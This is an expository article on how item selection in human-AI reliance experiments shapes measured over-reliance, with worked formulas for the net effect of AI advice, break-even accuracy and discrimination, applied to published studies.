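# Item selection in human-AI reliance experiments and what their results can show

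## How a reliance experiment works and where its items come from

In a reliance experiment, people answer questions with help from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and researchers record when they follow it. Researchers in human-computer interaction and neighbouring fields run these studies because an imperfect adviser is most useful to people who can take its good advice and reject the bad. This ability is called appropriate reliance. Over-reliance is following the AI when its answer is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, so a person can have one without the other. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts a program for predicting reoffending but bases a sentence on it anyway, perhaps for want of an alternative.

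An item in a reliance experiment is a question or case together with the AI's answer to it. The choice of items partly determines what the experiment finds.

### One trial

In a typical experiment, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people from Prolific, a platform for paid research participation, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by crowd workers. A participant reads a review without help, marks it as genuine or fake, and rates their confidence. They then see the AI's answer, keep or change their own, rate their confidence again, and move on without learning whether the review was genuine. There are sixteen reviews, and each correct decision earns 12 cents on top of a base payment. The format comes from older research on how people take advice from other people, where it is known as the judge-advisor system.

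With two possible answers, a trial can end in eight ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of naming these outcomes, each used in ten of the studies. One depends only on whether the AI was right and whether the final answer was right. The other, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, also depends on the first answer. The last column below gives invented counts for a group that completes 100 trials.

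| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Name by final answer alone | Name by change of answer | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right (kept) | appropriate reliance | none | 45 |
| right | right | wrong (switched) | under-reliance | none | 0 |
| right | wrong | right (kept) | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | 15 |
| right | wrong | wrong (switched) | over-reliance | over-reliance | 5 |
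| wrong | right | right (switched) | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | 10 |
| wrong | right | wrong (kept) | under-reliance | under-reliance | 15 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong (kept) | over-reliance | none | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right (switched) | appropriate reliance | none | 0 |

A less common vocabulary names every row, but some of the names are unhelpful. For example, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, call a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "beneficial over-reliance", although nearly everyone else uses "over-reliance" for a mistake.

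The table also works only when there are two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, so a person and the AI could both be wrong and still disagree. A person who switched to the AI's answer in such a trial would still be wrong.

### The measures

The common measures are all fractions of these counts. They differ in which trials go on the bottom.

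| Measure | Trials counted | Out of | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answer matches the AI's | all trials | 70/100 = 70% |
| Switch rate | person changes to the AI's answer | trials with disagreement at the start | 15/45 = 33% |
| Over-reliance, by final answer | final answer matches the AI's wrong one | trials where the AI is wrong | 15/30 = 50% |
| Over-reliance, by change | person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | trials where the person starts right and the AI is wrong | 5/20 = 25% |
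| Under-reliance, by final answer | final answer is wrong although the AI is right | trials where the AI is right | 15/70 = 21% |
| Under-reliance, by change | person keeps a wrong answer against the AI's right one | trials where the person starts wrong and the AI is right | 15/25 = 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | person changes a wrong answer to the AI's right one | trials where the person starts wrong and the AI is right | 10/25 = 40% |
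| Relative self-reliance | person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one | trials where the person starts right and the AI is wrong | 15/20 = 75% |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures as a pair. A perfect user would score 100% on both. Another measure, the weight of advice, applies to numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves from their first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

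An agreement rate of 70% may overstate how much the person relied on the AI. In 55 of those 70 trials, the person had already given the AI's answer before seeing it, so the record doesn't show whether the AI made any difference. This is why Schemmer and colleagues leave out every trial on which the person and the AI agree at the start. If the person keeps the shared answer, they may have relied on the AI or on themselves. If they change to a different answer, it is odd to call that reliance at all. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, restrict their measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements for the same reason.

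The example also gives at least three different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour, so a reported rate means little without its definition. Over-reliance occurs in 50% of the trials where the AI was wrong, or in 25% of the trials where the AI was wrong and the person had started out right. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 5 out of 45, or 11%. That formula does not match the final-answer definition in their review's table of outcomes.

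The relative measures can also mislead, because a person can score well on relative self-reliance simply by never switching. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative self-reliance of 71.9% and a relative AI reliance of 29.6%. This means that when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. These rates are close to what one would see if people could not tell right advice from wrong and were just reluctant to change their minds. It is therefore doubtful that the high self-reliance figure shows people could recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues suggest. A second group, who also saw the words that had driven the AI's verdict, switched to right advice 38.9% of the time (a borderline difference, p = 0.05) and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time. This group perhaps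 showed some discrimination, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, apart from how often they follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to separate discrimination from how often people follow advice, and they propose measuring the losses from each separately.

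Campagner and colleagues point out that leaving out the agreements also widens the margins of error, because the rates then rest on fewer trials. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, so sixteen reviews picked at random would have contained about two wrong verdicts. Since participants working alone were right only about 55% of the time, each person would have supplied roughly one trial for relative self-reliance, which is too few to measure much. Researchers who want to study over-reliance therefore have a strong practical reason to show people more wrong answers than the AI would normally give.

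Schemmer and colleagues did that, giving each participant four fakes that the AI had caught, four that it had missed, four genuine reviews that it had passed and four that it had wrongly flagged. They gave participants a general idea of the AI but no figures for its performance. People who saw only the AI's verdicts were slightly less accurate with the AI than without it (53.9% against 55.5%), which is less surprising given that the AI's accuracy on these sixteen items was 50%.

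### Four ways of choosing items

Suppose a travel site gives its moderators an AI that marks reviews as genuine or fake. The site receives 50,000 reviews a month, and the AI marks 90% of them correctly. A research team wants to know how the moderators use the AI. The item population is the full set of cases the team wants to draw a conclusion about, which here is every review the site receives.

The team could collect genuine reviews so gushing that the AI marks them as fake, add fakes written to be dull enough that the AI lets them through, and show the moderators forty of these reviews. Items like these are called adversarial because the team has picked or built them knowing that the AI or the user is likely to get them wrong. They can show that a failure is possible and what it looks like, but not how often moderators meet such reviews in an ordinary week.

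The team could instead use a fixed-error set, in which it decides the share of errors in advance. It might show thirty reviews that the AI got right and ten that it got wrong. This 25% error rate is unrelated to the AI's 10% error rate on the site. Fixing the share doesn't determine which errors are included. The team could draw the ten at random from all the AI's mistakes or pick the ten most convincing, and moderators might do far worse on the convincing ones.

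With a random sample, the team makes neither decision. A computer draws 400 of the month's 50,000 reviews, each with the same chance, and about 40 of the AI's verdicts on them are wrong because the AI is wrong about 10% of the time. Some reviews can have a higher chance of being drawn than others, as long as the team knows each review's chance. As with the hotel reviews, the drawback is that the moderators spend most of their time on items where the AI is right.

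Finally, the team could select no items and instead log what the moderators do with the reviews that come up on their shifts, including which ones they check. These reviews are naturalistic items, which are cases that arise in people's own use of a system. They are closest to what the team wants to know about, but they are also the hardest to score. The reviews have no answer key, and if the AI's verdict is on the screen from the start, the moderators give no first answer to compare with their final one.

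Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that agreement and switch rates require a single decision point and a known right answer. In a conversation with a chatbot, the user may take one paragraph of a reply and drop the next, or adopt a way of framing the problem without adopting any particular claim. Advice about a career may have no right answer. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft, how often users check sources, and whether people eventually reach their goals. For fluent, persuasive answers, they also propose plotting how often people rely on such answers against how often the answers are correct, using data from controlled studies with planted errors. Planting errors would supply enough wrong answers for the plot, but researchers would again have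 to choose how many to include and how hard they are to spot.

### What the field usually does

Eckhardt and colleagues call the state of the research "rather chaotic and unstructured", and the counts in Raees and Papangelis support this description. Of the 22 studies, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance, and 8 each under-reliance, agreement and switching. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and in nearly half of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. In a separate review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the field for largely neglecting to recreate realistic decisions.

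Seven of the 22 studies, about a third, used a simulated AI, which means that the researchers supplied its answers. They therefore decided how accurate it was and which items it got wrong, and they had no wider set of real AI answers to sample from. *For Those About to Rely* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024), an older and larger survey, found simulated systems in nine of 55 experiments, about 16%. The two reviews selected their studies differently, so the gap is weak evidence of any trend.

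They differ even more on when the advice appears. In Schaschek and colleagues' collection, 29 experiments showed it after the person had settled on an answer and 26 showed it before. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step trial in 20 of the 22 they reviewed, but they included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures need a first answer. When the advice comes first, researchers can compute little beyond agreement and the final-answer version of over-reliance. Schaschek and colleagues also found that 80% of the experiments used low-stakes tasks and that 73% gave participants no feedback, so people had little chance to learn how good the AI was.

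Both reviews sort experiments by task, participants, kind of AI and many other features, but neither has a category for how the researchers chose the items. A reader who wants to compare two over-reliance rates from this literature has to look for that information in each study's methods section, which may not include it.

Concern about where an experiment's items come from is older than AI. The psychologist Egon Brunswik made it a principle that items should come from the environment to which the results are meant to apply. Suppose an experiment finds that people accept half of an AI's wrong answers, and that a warning label reduces this to 40%. The same people might accept a different share of the wrong answers they meet at work, but the label might still help, perhaps by as much. A change of items could therefore affect one finding and not the other, and the general question is which conclusions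 would still hold with different items.

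## How the AI's accuracy changes the measured harm

Changing the share of items the AI gets wrong can change whether its advice seems to help or harm people, even if they respond to right and wrong advice exactly as before. The invented group from the tables above completed 100 trials. On the 70 trials where the AI was right, the group's right answers rose from 45 before the advice to 55 after it, an increase of 14.3 percentage points. On the 30 trials where the AI was wrong, they fell from 20 to 15, a decrease of 16.7 points. Overall, right answers rose from 65 to 70. Now suppose the researcher uses 50 items that the AI gets right and 50 that it gets wrong. With the same percentage-point changes, the group gains about seven right answers on the first 50 items and loses about eight on the rest, so the advice now does slight harm.

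### The net effect and the break-even point

The general version needs three numbers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy on the items in the experiment. The gain is the rise in people's accuracy, compared with working alone, on items where the AI is right. The loss is the fall in their accuracy on items where the AI is wrong. Then:

net effect of advice = *a* × gain − (1 − *a*) × loss

This is an average over the two kinds of item, in which each kind counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Advice makes no overall difference when the two terms are equal, and solving *a* × gain = (1 − *a*) × loss for *a* gives:

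break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss)

The break-even accuracy for the invented group is 54%. Each extra point of AI accuracy adds about 0.3 points to the net effect, because the slope is the gain plus the loss. So the mix of items matters most for people who respond strongly to advice. Someone who ignores the AI has a gain and a loss of zero, so the choice of items would not change their net effect.

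In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people did 1.6 points worse with the AI's verdict than alone. The mix of reviews the AI got right and wrong probably determined whether its verdict helped or hurt overall. If people working alone do equally well on both kinds of review, the experiment's switch rates imply that the verdict raised their accuracy by about 13 points on reviews the AI got right and lowered it by about 16 on those it got wrong. The AI was right on 50% of the chosen reviews, and at that accuracy the formula gives a net effect of −1.2 points, close to the observed 1.6-point drop. At the AI's general accuracy of 86%, the formula gives an improvement of about 9 points.

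### Ten datasets

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI's accuracy averaged 77% and ranged from 52% for news headlines to 87% for hotel reviews.

Berger and colleagues wanted to compare ordinary advice with a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. Under this rule, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Berger and colleagues simulated the rule by pairing up people who had worked without AI.

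When the AI was right, the second-person rule was 15.9 points more accurate than people alone and 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice, so advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points. When the AI was wrong, the rule was 17.2 points less accurate than people alone and 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice, so advice lowered people's accuracy by about 5.3 points. The net effects in the next table are calculated from these differences and do not appear in the paper.

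| AI accuracy | Advice compared with people alone | Second-person rule compared with advice | Second-person rule compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.1 points | −0.7 points | −0.6 points |
| 77% | +3.0 points | +5.3 points | +8.3 points |
| 95% | +5.0 points | +9.3 points | +14.3 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 49% | 53% | 52% |

On a test set where half the AI's answers are wrong, advice looks worthless. The same behaviour is worth 3 points when the AI is 77% accurate and 5 points when it is 95% accurate. The ranking of plain advice and the rule also reverses. A hospital that tested both on a half-wrong set would conclude that plain advice is slightly better, and also cheaper, because the rule needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At the AI's actual accuracy, the rule would be the better choice if the hospital cared only about accuracy.

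The rule does so badly at 50% because it amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI. If each person is right with probability *p* and everyone's errors are unrelated, an AI that is right half the time adds nothing to the vote. When the AI is right, the vote fails only if both people are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is *p*(1 − *p*) better than one person alone. When the AI is wrong, the vote succeeds only if both people are right, so its accuracy is *p*², which is *p*(1 − *p*) worse. The gain and the loss are equal, so the break-even accuracy is exactly 50% however good the people are. The break-even in the real data is slightly higher, probably because the items that the AI got wrong were also harder for people.

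Berger and colleagues report a pooled advantage of 4.45 points for the rule over advice, not the 5.3 in the table. The difference seems to come from the averaging. The 77% figure for AI accuracy counts each dataset equally, but more than half of the cases come from the rearrest data, where the AI was right only 67% of the time. If each case counts equally, AI accuracy is about 73% and the formula gives 4.4 points. The ten separate results in the paper's appendix fit this explanation, since they average 4.5 points when each case counts equally and 3.4 when each dataset does. At 73% accuracy, advice improves on people alone by about 2.6 points. So even the pooled result depends on the mix of items, which here came from how many cases each dataset happened to contain.

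### One behaviour, several rates of over-reliance

The AI's accuracy also affects some measures of over-reliance but not others. Berger and colleagues estimated how often people followed the AI when it disagreed with them. The AI was wrong in 23% of all trials. In 13% of all trials, the AI was wrong and the person's initial answer was right, and people followed the AI in 20% of these. In the other 10%, the person had reached the same wrong answer alone and presumably kept it.

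The AI was wrong in 23% of all trials. This included 10% where the user made the same mistake and 13% where the user disagreed with the AI. Users switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20% of those disagreements, or about 3% of all trials. Over-reliance was therefore 20% when measured over the disagreements, but 55% when measured over all trials with a wrong AI, because the second measure also counts the shared mistakes.

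The next table shows how each rate would change if the experimenter varied the AI's accuracy and people kept responding to right and wrong advice as before. It includes the version from the appendix of Raees and Papangelis, which divides by all initial disagreements.

| Over-reliance counted out of | AI accuracy 50% | AI accuracy 77% | AI accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| all trials | 5.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
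| all trials with initial disagreement | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| trials where a wrong AI disagreed with the user | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| all trials with a wrong AI | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The first rate is the closest to how often an AI misleads someone in practice, but only if the AI is as accurate in the experiment as it is in practice. A researcher who makes the AI wrong half the time instead of 5% of the time multiplies this rate by ten. The last two rates leave out the trials where the AI is right, so they are better for comparing experiments with different error rates. They don't measure how often people meet a wrong answer, though, so a figure of 55% is far above the chance of being misled on an ordinary day.

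The 55% figure also includes many mistakes that the AI didn't cause. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, uses this broad definition. When participants saw only the AI's label, tutors over-relied in 66.0% of the trials where the AI was wrong, and participants from Prolific did so in 75.5%. The study also reports an over-reliance rate for a control group that saw no AI suggestions. That group can't have relied on the AI, so its rate measures how hard the questions were. This rate was significantly lower than the rates of the groups with AI suggestions, and the difference is a better guide to the AI's effect than the rates themselves. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where a participant first disagreed with a wrong AI and then switched to its answer, so its rates are not comparable with the tutoring figures.

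The switch rates in Berger and colleagues are rough. In four of the ten datasets, the researchers had to infer switching by comparing people who saw advice with other people who didn't. In the colonoscopy data, doctors judged the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart, so some apparent switches to the AI's answer may have been ordinary changes of mind. Together with the 34% of the time that people adopted right advice they had disagreed with, the switch rates imply a gain of about 9 points and a loss of about 11, roughly double those in the previous table. The switch rates leave out changes away from an answer on which the doctor and the AI had agreed, but these changes shrink both the gain and the loss in the accuracy figures. The larger gain and loss put the break-even accuracy at 55% rather than 49%. Advice may therefore do slight harm or none when the AI is wrong on half the items,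 but either way it does much less good than when the AI is 77% accurate.

### Following too much or too little

In many experiments the advice is on the screen from the start and people give only one answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how reliance and accuracy are related in such trials when there are two possible answers. A final answer is right if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. If *h* is the share of right advice that people follow and *f* is the share of wrong advice that they follow, this comes to:

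final accuracy = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*)

People who follow an AI equally often can differ in accuracy, depending on which recommendations they follow. Suppose an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If those are the seven right ones, the person scores 100%. If the person follows all three wrong ones and only four right ones, the score is 40%. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong would score 58% on average. In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a* and the person follows a share *A* of its advice, both in percent, the person's final accuracy can lie anywhere between |*A* + *a* − 100| and 100 − |*A* − *a*|.

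A person can reach 100% accuracy only if the share of advice they follow equals the share the AI gets right. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore define over-reliance, for a whole set of items, as following a larger share than the AI gets right, and under-reliance as following a smaller one. They acknowledge that other researchers apply these terms to single decisions. Their definition is convenient when participants give no answer before seeing the advice, but it makes the label depend heavily on the items.

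In an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, participants followed 85.9% of recommendations from an AI that was right 67.4% of the time. This counts as over-reliance if the term means following the AI more often than it is right. The breakdown in a reanalysis implies that they followed 85% of the right recommendations and 87% of the wrong ones, so they did not distinguish between the two. If they had behaved the same way on items where the AI was 90% accurate, they would have followed about 85% of its advice and been labelled under-reliant. A designer might then try to make them trust the AI more, although the problem in both cases is that they cannot tell its good advice from its bad.

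Berger and colleagues measure discrimination with *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory that is calculated without reference to the AI's accuracy. They take the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice in trials with initial disagreement, convert each rate to a position on the normal curve, and subtract the second from the first. The result is zero for someone who follows both kinds of advice equally often. For the average rates of 34% and 20%, it is about 0.43, which is low. The AI's accuracy still affects how willing people should be to follow its advice. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people with weak discrimination usually do better by accepting more of its advice, and when it is less accurate they do better by accepting less.

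The mix also limits how much a human can improve on the AI. A perfect user can add 30 percentage points if the AI is 70% accurate on the chosen items, but only 10 if it is 90% accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person must follow more than 40% of the advice to have any chance of beating the AI alone when it is 70% accurate, and more than 80% when it is 90% accurate. When there are few items, a person can also beat the AI by luck. In the example with ten recommendations, someone who picks seven to follow at random will do so 18.3% of the time. Human oversight can therefore look valuable in a short test with many AI errors, even when the overseer cannot spot mistakes.

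### When some errors cost more than others

The calculation so far treats every wrong answer as equally serious. If losing a right answer by following wrong advice instead does *k* times as much harm as gaining one from right advice does good, the loss term in the net effect is multiplied by *k*. The break-even accuracy becomes *k* × loss / (gain + *k* × loss). With the gain of 5.5 points and loss of 5.3 from the ten datasets, a *k* of 3 raises the break-even from 49% to 74%. An AI that is right 77% of the time would then do only slightly more good than harm. If the mistakes the AI causes are only a third as serious as the ones it prevents, the break-even falls to 24%.

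The harm from a mistake usually depends on the kind of mistake, not on whether the AI caused it. Missing a disease is typically worse than a false alarm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) scores a way of making decisions by adding its share of false negatives (missed cases) to its share of false positives (false alarms), with the false positives multiplied by how bad one is relative to a false negative. If advice prevents 10 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients and causes 20 false alarms, it adds ten errors. It still reduces the total harm if a false alarm is less than half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

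Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this scoring to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people after arrest without a deposit or to require cash bail. In randomly selected hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-assessment tool. A false negative here is releasing someone without a deposit who then misses a court date or commits a crime, and a false positive is requiring bail from someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe how people required to post bail would have behaved if they had been released without it, so the tool's accuracy is unknown and the gain and the loss can't be separated.

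The net effect can still be estimated. Recommendations were randomly assigned to hearings, so the hearings with and without one should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge correctly releases more of them in one group, unnecessary bail must be lower there by the same amount. The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases after seeing its recommendation and 69.9% without seeing it, but the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Since people disagree about how bad unnecessary bail is, Ben-Michael and colleagues also propose testing which relative weights for the two kinds of error would rule out one way of deciding or the other, instead of fixing the weights in advance.

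Weighting errors by the harm they cause can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. In all ten datasets in Berger and colleagues, the second-person rule found more of the positive cases than people with advice did, but it was better at clearing the negative cases in only five. In the other five, the choice between the rule and plain advice depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

Treating some mistakes as worse than others may change how people behave as well as how their behaviour is scored. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) includes a case study in which a missed disease counts three times as much as a false alarm. The experts in it become less willing to accept advice that contradicts their finding of disease, and more willing to accept advice that contradicts their finding of health. Both the gain and the loss would then differ from those in an experiment where all mistakes count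 equally, as they do in most studies that pay participants per correct answer.

### The assumption behind the arithmetic

All the calculations that vary the AI's accuracy assume that the gain and the loss stay the same when the mix of items changes. This may be false because people notice how often the AI fails and adjust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more over-reliance errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Some researchers choose their error rate with this in mind. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, gave each participant nine right recommendations and three wrong ones so that there would be enough errors to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants would distrust the system.

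Such adjustments matter less when the AI is more accurate. At 95% accuracy, wrong advice makes up only 5% of items. If complacent users lost 16 points on those items instead of 5.3, the net effect in the ten datasets would fall from 5.0 points to 4.4. With a gain of 5.5 points from correct advice, no possible loss could make the net effect negative. At 77% accuracy, the loss would have to reach about 18 points before advice did net harm. The conclusion that advice helps on average when the AI is highly accurate is fairly safe, unless the rare mistakes have very serious consequences. The conclusion that advice makes no difference at 50% accuracy is fragile, since a one-point change in either the gain or the loss moves the result by half a point.

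The gain and the loss can also change because the items are of a different kind. The same thing can happen with diagnostic tests. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. In principle, neither depends on how common the disease is, just as the gain and the loss do not depend on how often the AI is wrong. But clinics where the disease is common tend to see different kinds of patients, as well as more sick ones, and this can change both measures. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence.

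When researchers add wrong answers to an experiment, the harm they measure can depend on which items they choose. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* placed all its wrong recommendations on treatments that a statistical model rated as borderline, to make the mistakes realistic. The loss it measured is therefore for borderline cases, and could be quite different for a system that also makes obvious mistakes.

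## When accepting a wrong answer is a mistake

Most over-reliance rates count the wrong answers people accept. But someone who accepts a wrong answer may still have made a sensible choice given what they could know. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore separate two standards. The usual definition of appropriate reliance is outcome-graded, because it depends on whether the advice proves right. Under the strategy-graded standard, people rely appropriately if they accept advice whenever they should expect the AI to do better than they would.

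Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard. They imagine that an AI gives the same verdict on two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded standard, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart. Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should take the AI's answer, but about once in 100,000 cases this will count as over-reliance under the outcome-graded standard.

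Outcomes still matter. A patient whose cancer is missed is no better off because the doctor had good reason to trust the AI, and the net effect of advice depends only on how many answers end up right. But the fact that people accepted wrong answers does not by itself show that they trusted the AI too much, because that is a claim about the quality of their decisions.

### A worked case

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A user is right 65% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The user knows both rates but has no other clue about who is right on a particular item. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is the AI. The second column of figures repeats the calculation for a set of items where the AI is wrong half the time.

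| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI right and user wrong | 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28 | 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175 |
| AI wrong and user right | 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13 | 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325 |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 0.28 / 0.41 = 0.68 | 0.175 / 0.50 = 0.35 |
| Best choice when they disagree | follow the AI | keep own answer |
| Accuracy with the best choice | 80% | 65% |

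In the first column, the user should follow the AI every time. Over 100 items, this corrects 28 of their mistakes and changes 13 of their right answers to wrong ones. Their over-reliance, measured on the trials where they started right and the AI was wrong, is 100%, but no other policy available to them would do better. Always following the AI slightly beats the second-person rule that Berger and colleagues tested, which would score 78.7% here.

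On the half-wrong set, the same policy scores 50%, which is 15 points worse than ignoring the AI. But a user who keeps following the AI has made a poor decision only if they could have found out that it was now wrong half the time.

The assumption that errors are unrelated affects the 0.68 but not the choice. Items that the user and the AI both get right count equally towards their accuracies, so the AI must be right in 15 more disagreements per 100 items than the user, however their errors overlap. Depending on that overlap, the AI could be right in anywhere from 64% to 100% of the disagreements.

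Overlap between the user's errors and the AI's matters more when the two agree. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they share is right 88% of the time. If they make enough of the same mistakes that they disagree on only 20 items in 100, a shared answer is right 78% of the time. A user who then treats the AI as an independent second opinion will be too confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In their model, it can leave people worse off with a weak AI than with none, even though the AI's advice contains useful information.

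The user's 65% is also an average over easy and hard items. Suppose they are 90% sure of an answer, and are right nine times in ten when they feel that sure. If the AI disagrees, it has only a 31% chance (0.08 / 0.26) of being right, so the user should keep their answer. In general, they should follow the AI only when their own confidence is below 80%. People can also learn where an AI tends to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. Accepting a wrong answer is more clearly a mistake when the person had this kind of warning.

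### Two ways to lose accuracy

Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure reliance by grading the participant's strategy. They compare participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and everything else on the screen. This decision-maker also knows how that information relates to the correct answers across the experiment's items, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected score. The decision-maker's average score is the rational benchmark. The baseline is the average score from always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is higher.

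In the worked case, the user and the AI disagree on 41 of 100 items. Suppose 31 of these are ordinary cases, where the AI is right 26 times, and 10 are unusual cases, where it is right only twice. A participant follows the AI on 36 of the 41.

| Choice in the 41 disagreements | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 80 |
| Follow it on ordinary cases only (rational benchmark) | 86 |
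| Follow it 36 times, choosing the cases as well as possible | 83 |
| What the participant did | 79 |

The participant falls seven points short of the benchmark. Three of these come from following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other four come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, six points here, so that experiments with different payment rules are easier to compare.

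This participant over-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, because they follow the AI in 88% of disagreements and the rational decision-maker does so in 76%. But simply telling them to trust the AI less would be bad advice. If they followed it in five fewer cases, chosen at random, their score would fall from 79 to about 77. They need to learn which cases are unusual. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

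They applied the method to three published experiments, the first of which, by Lai and Tan, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even a perfectly rational person could hardly have improved on the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had less discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, although their reliance loss was similar. This is slightly odd, because an overall accuracy figure is the same on every item. Perhaps it helped people decide how confident they had to be before overruling the AI.

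The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations of its answers didn't improve their results further. The researchers suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their overall loss came from poor discrimination.

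In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction at the start and people who first answered alone. The reanalysis found that those who first answered alone had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

The discrimination losses in the main analysis probably overstate how much participants lost through bad decisions. When every item is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on items identical to a given one. Guo and colleagues therefore set the benchmark at an upper bound, which in effect assumes that the rational decision-maker knows the answers. Some of the loss then comes from errors that nobody could have foreseen, as it does under the outcome-graded standard. They also grouped similar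 items to get a more cautious estimate, and report that it supported their conclusions.

### What participants need to know

Unlike the rational decision-maker, participants often don't know how often the AI is right on the experiment's items. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can blame participants for a loss only if the study gave them enough information to identify the best decision. Participants need to know the possible answers and how the study will score them. They also need a way to estimate the chance that the AI is right, such as its accuracy on the items, a set of solved examples or a reliable probability with each answer. Feedback after each trial can also provide this information, but people usually need many trials to learn much from it.

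Hullman, Kale and Hartline checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had right answers and the condition applied, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, seven of them to every group and three to only some groups. Four more described their procedure too vaguely to judge. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate their answers. The sample is several years old, so current practice may be better or worse.

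Some studies gave participants information that was wrong for the items they saw. In the most common case Hullman and colleagues found, the study reported the AI's accuracy on its general test data but used items on which its accuracy was different. A study with a fixed-error set will have this problem unless the researchers report the AI's accuracy on that set.

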